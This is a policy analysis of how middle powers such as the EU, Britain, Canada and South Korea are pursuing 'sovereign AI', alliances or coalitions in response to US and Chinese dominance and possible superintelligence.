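Several governments have responded with plans for "sovereign AI". Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses this term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. The definition is loose enough to cover both a government that fills a national data centre with American chips and one that trains its own frontier model.

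### Pooling, specialising and allying

Middle powers could pool their money and computing power. The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes a club that might include the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. But the United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a club of every other country would have only about 10%.

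The club would also have to decide quickly, which is hard for the EU, its largest likely member. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) point out that EU budget and tax measures still need unanimity. Hungary once used its veto to delay an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine.

A country could instead specialise in something that everyone else needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea leads in making the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. This gives both countries bargaining power, but using it is risky. ASML relies on American technology, including lasers from its own American division, so the United States can restrict its sales too. Threatening to withhold supplies from the United States would endanger the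 security guarantees and cloud services that Europe depends on, while threatening China would give it more reason to develop its own machines.

The third option is to ally with a superpower. Chatham House considers the United Arab Emirates the best example, because it offered capital and energy in return for access to advanced American models and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, a large American data centre project. The arrangement works only while the superpower is willing and able to provide access.

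In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model, because of domestic concerns about cybersecurity. America's allies lost access to the model as a side effect. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that officials did not seriously consider how the shutdown would affect those allies.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper from December 2025, has a harsher name for allying with a superpower in a race to superintelligence: the "Vassal's Wager". The paper assumes that AI will take over AI research and that governments will not agree to stop it. A middle power that makes the wager then needs four things to go well:

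1. Its patron builds superintelligence before any rival does.
2. The patron keeps control of it.
3. The patron avoids a devastating war with the rivals it is about to overtake.
4. The patron respects its ally's sovereignty afterwards, although the ally could do nothing if it didn't.

If each of these has a 90% chance of going well once the earlier ones have, the wager has a 66% chance of succeeding. At 70% each, that chance falls to 24%.

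However, staying neutral would not remove most of the danger, because a neutral country would also suffer from a war between the superpowers or from a superintelligence that nobody controlled. An alliance can affect mainly who wins and how the winner treats the ally. For a state that believes the race is unstoppable, allying with a superpower could still be the best choice.

The fourth condition is a version of Fearon's commitment problem, because the patron makes its promise while it still needs the ally. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests trying to ensure that superintelligence would refuse to crush middle powers. It also mentions putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space, to give the United States a reason to keep its side of a deal. An American government that expected to win would have little reason to agree.

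### Binding the leader by agreement

A companion paper by the same group, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes that middle powers try to stop the race without waiting for a superpower to join them. Coalition members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. If an outsider's research became more dangerous, the members would move together from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right to self-defence. Members would also accept inspections under a scheme such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), designed for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

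The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world output and 20% of the world's population. The EU has about 17% of world output, so it could reach the output threshold with a few partners. But it has only about 5% of the world's population, and adding Britain, Canada and South Korea brings the total to roughly 7%. To reach 20%, the coalition would need India or half a dozen other populous countries.

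In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht objects that the plan gives its members no way out and great rewards for defecting. For example, while the others boycotted American AI, a defector could have access to it, along with new investment and Washington's gratitude.

The plan's designers acknowledge that delay would make it less effective. A superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept total isolation for a chance of complete victory. Middle powers would therefore have to act well before anyone could prove that they needed to.

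### How prepared Europe is for AGI

Negele and colleagues published their study in December 2025 and reissued it in May 2026 without updating the research. They reviewed about 300 sources between July and November 2025 and assessed how well European governments understand frontier AI, what resources and leverage they have, and whether their strategies are coherent and large enough. This kind of review depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They also read mainly English-language sources, which is a drawback in a study that compares France with Germany.

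RAND's paper "Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI" concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe is not ready for it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote in its AI Continent Action Plan that the next generation of frontier models could be a leap towards AGI. In 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026.

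The EU's strategies do not form a coherent plan for AGI. Several Commission departments and 27 national governments share responsibility, and they have no common assumptions about when AGI might arrive or what it would do.

The strategies are also small compared with American private investment. The InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, but only about €7 billion of that was new public money. The EU planned up to five "gigafactories", large data centres for AI, with about 500,000 advanced chips between them. OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025.

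Negele and colleagues also found that governments differ greatly in their ability to follow what is happening at the frontier:

| Government | Main source of expertise | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute, with £100 million at the start, and at least 300 people working on AI across it and its parent department | None noted in the comparison |
| European Union | AI Office, with €46 million at the start and legal powers to demand information from companies | Slow hiring, and no authority over defence |
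| France | A group of existing institutes that can work on national security | Less stable budget, and possible rivalry between the institutes |
| Germany | Small units in many ministries and agencies | No institute, and no central body for tracking AI |

The AI Office's starting budget came to about 10 cents per EU resident, while the British institute's came to about €1.60 per resident of Britain. But a government could hire the best researchers, listen to the argument that one state will dominate, and reject it.

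The study's main recommendation was that von der Leyen commission a report on preparing for AGI from a small team of experts, who would deliver it within about six months and present it to the EU's national leaders.

### What the Commission has done since

There is no public sign that von der Leyen commissioned that report. A group of experts wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) between May and September, but no EU institution asked or paid for it. The Commission had meanwhile chosen a different subject, industrial AI. On 3 June 2026 it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the German company Siemens, as its envoy for that field, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI*.

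In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen said Europe didn't have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence. Her new claim also comes close to denying the dominance argument that most of the gains go to whoever leads at the frontier.

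Von der Leyen takes some long-run dangers seriously. In the same speech she warned that self-improving models posed a growing risk, and said she would invite the leading labs to discuss how to "pace the frontier". She also warned that adversaries would soon have models capable of hacking on an unprecedented scale. In response, she announced partnerships and a meeting, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She promised more computing power without saying how much or what it would cost.

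Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe did not need to win the race to build the largest models, but needed enough expertise in models and hardware to keep any advantage in using them. If expertise in frontier AI makes further expertise easier to gain, a country that only uses AI may gradually lose the ability to judge what it is buying.

By 30 November, von der Leyen was putting more emphasis on frontier models. She said that Europe had to build them faster and that access to the best ones was "a question of geopolitical power", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. Without its own AI, she said, Europe's progress would be "at the mercy of others". The fear here is that foreign suppliers might cut Europe off, which would make sense even if several American and Chinese companies stayed level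 indefinitely.

The Commission brought Snabe's blueprint forward from March 2027 because AI was moving so fast (IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026)). The EU now plans seven gigafactories. According to Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*, Snabe wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to rise from less than 5% to 15% by 2030, and says Europe has 12 to 18 months to speed up its use of AI.

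If the world's capacity doubled every year until 2030, it would be 16 times as large as today. To hold 15% of it, Europe would need about 48 times its present capacity, or growth of about 2.6-fold every year. Europe is starting from a low base. Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (2026) reports the blueprint's estimate that just two American data centre sites would have more AI capacity than all of Europe by the end of 2026.

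The blueprint is only advice. A public consultation on it runs until 22 January 2027, and the Commission will review progress in March.

### Britain

The British government founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to give officials a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In its 2025 spending review, the government promised the institute another £240 million. One of the institute's teams studies where AI is heading and briefs senior decision-makers, so British ministers probably have better access to the arguments about AGI than most other European ministers.

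Britain has also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, under the slogan "AI maker, not an AI taker". At the same time, it is pursuing alliance with the United States through a technology agreement that involves £31 billion of investment in British AI infrastructure, 62 times the unit's maximum budget. American companies are among the main investors.

In autumn 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that Britain would lead work towards a global agreement on AI. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced stronger cyber defences and said the government would consider making companies report serious AI incidents. Yet Britain did not sign a statement in which 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). British ministers may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with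 Washington, since Britain's AI Security Institute has extensive access to American models for testing.

Some members of Parliament have gone further than ministers by signing ControlAI's statement on superintelligence or sponsoring an amendment on catastrophic AI risk. But they were worried that people could lose control of AI, rather than that one state could use it to dominate the others.

### Canada

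At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together so that stronger states could not coerce them. His argument was about power in general and applies to tariffs and energy as much as to AI.

Little came of the speech at first. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a June meeting in Ottawa where one policy adviser said there had been hardly any meaningful follow-up, and that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development. At the G7 summit in France that same week, Carney reportedly accepted that the United States could lead an international coalition on AI risks.

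Cooperation increased in the autumn. Carney attended the September speech in which von der Leyen proposed expanding the EU–Canada trade agreement into an alliance that would also cover AI and security. Canada signed the statement on frontier models, whose other signatories included Australia, Singapore and the UAE. The statement contains none of the trade restrictions or penalties that the proposed coalition against superintelligence would need.

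The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) describes how Canada gave up on a comprehensive AI law in favour of narrower laws, its own computing capacity and coalitions on particular issues. Carney made an announcement on digital sovereignty in Montreal on 29 October, but the largest commitment came earlier. In its April 2024 budget, the previous government promised C$2 billion for computing power, mainly so that Canadian researchers and companies would not have to go abroad for it. Neither Trump's return to office nor Carney's speech can explain the original decision, because both came later.

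Canadian officials had also thought about AGI. The exercise that the Privy Council Office co-hosted in 2025 led CIGI to conclude that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including one with AGI. Governments can follow that advice without believing a particular forecast.

### South Korea

On 4 November 2025, President Lee Jae Myung asked South Korea's parliament for 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) to spend on AI in 2026, up from 3.3 trillion won the year before. He told legislators that a country that started a day late in the age of AI would fall a generation behind, and that he wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

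Lee's claim that a lead of a day could grow into a generation sounds like the dominance argument, because this could hardly happen unless being ahead helped a country pull further ahead. His goal of finishing third does not fit that argument, since if the winner takes everything, third place is worth no more than thirtieth. The goal makes sense in an ordinary industrial race, where the third-largest producer of ships or memory chips can do very well. South Korea has run such races successfully before, which may be why its government sees AI in the same way.

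Segal also reports that South Korea and other middle powers hope for an advantage in one part of the AI supply chain, and expect that spreading AI through their economies could matter as much as inventing it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) uses South Korea as one of three examples of countries that delay choosing between rival systems of AI rules and cooperate selectively with each side. Hedging like this makes sense as long as a country expects no side to win outright.

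### Sensible insurance or sovereignty theatre

A government can justify spending on sovereign AI without any view on AGI. Suppose that losing access to foreign AI would do 100 units of harm to a country with no alternative, and 40 to a country whose own models are a year behind the best. If there is a one in five chance of losing access within ten years, having those models reduces the expected harm by 12 units. A programme that costs the equivalent of 5 units is then worth funding, for the same reason that a gas reserve can be. The shutdown of Fable 5 made the risk of losing access easier to imagine.

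*The Great AI Game*, which the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) produced with Austria's defence ministry, argues that states other than the two superpowers can get all the AI they strategically need without building frontier models. Open models, which anyone can download, have so far caught up with the frontier within months. But this depends on companies continuing to release them, and leading developers are trying to make their own models harder to copy.

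A model that is a year behind could keep hospitals and tax offices running. But if the dominance argument is right, the main danger is that a leading country with superintelligence could dictate terms, and this insurance would not prevent that. Leicht reasons that a country must make almost any sacrifice to build its own frontier system if it believes that frontier AI is decisive and that America cannot be relied on. He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". He has argued against both premises but thinks the evidence for them is growing.

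By that standard, every programme described here is far too small. If each of the seven planned European gigafactories had 100,000 chips, together they would have about 700,000, fewer than OpenAI expected to have in 2025.

Forethought's essay takes a third position. It accepts that superintelligence may come but advises middle powers not to build frontier models, because catching up with the United States would be so hard. It instead recommends factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, which powerful AI would need, and, for states that already have nuclear weapons, keeping those weapons secure. The essay also gives an economic reason for optimism, which is that if several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain will go to their customers, many of them outside the United States.

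RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is less hopeful about middle powers. It says they may fall further behind the leaders, though it expects the leaders to keep relying on resources from abroad. How much leverage this gives middle powers depends on what AI turns out to be useful for. Leicht points out in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that superpowers can more easily keep their best systems to themselves if these are mainly useful for war, but have more reason to sell them if the value lies in economic growth.

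### Whether the argument moved them

Officials in Brussels, London and Ottawa have heard the argument that AGI may arrive soon and could upset the balance of power. The evidence that officials in Seoul have heard it is weaker and consists mostly of speeches. There is less evidence that any of the four governments has seriously discussed the narrower claim that one state might dominate permanently.

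These governments rarely talk as if they believed the long-run argument about AI and the concentration of power. They usually complain that foreigners could withhold something they need. In an October 2025 draft of its Apply AI strategy, the European Commission warned that states and other groups could use Europe's dependence on outside AI technology as a weapon, according to Mediafax's *UE promovează o nouă strategie în domeniul AI*. The strategy put €1 billion from existing EU programmes into getting industry to use more AI, according to BusinessLIVE's *EU unveils €1bn drive to boost homegrown AI* (2025).

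Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers have not responded because they don't grasp how far and how fast AI is advancing. They might instead understand the argument and reject it, or accept it but see no way to respond. The last explanation fits the EU poorly, because a government that was worried but felt powerless could still take inexpensive steps, such as a six-month study of AGI. It fits Britain better, since Britain pays a team to study where AI is heading.

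The UAE may be the state that has come closest to knowingly making the Vassal's Wager. Negele and colleagues cite reports that several of its leaders are "true believers" in AGI, and its state-backed investment company is one of Stargate's main funders. But the UAE also wants to earn money from something other than oil, which would be reason enough to invest in data centres.

All four governments would probably have spent most of this money without the dominance argument. Canada and South Korea wanted to support their own industries, and Trump's return made Europeans much more anxious about American technology in general. The argument may have added urgency in South Korea, and in Britain it may have helped justify an institute that can follow frontier AI development.

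The British institute has lasted best so far. It has more money than at its founding and has continued through two changes of prime minister. The EU's sovereignty programme has also continued, but Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told Soares and Jahangir that it had not yet effectively reduced Europe's dependence on others. South Korea's spending needs parliament's approval every year.
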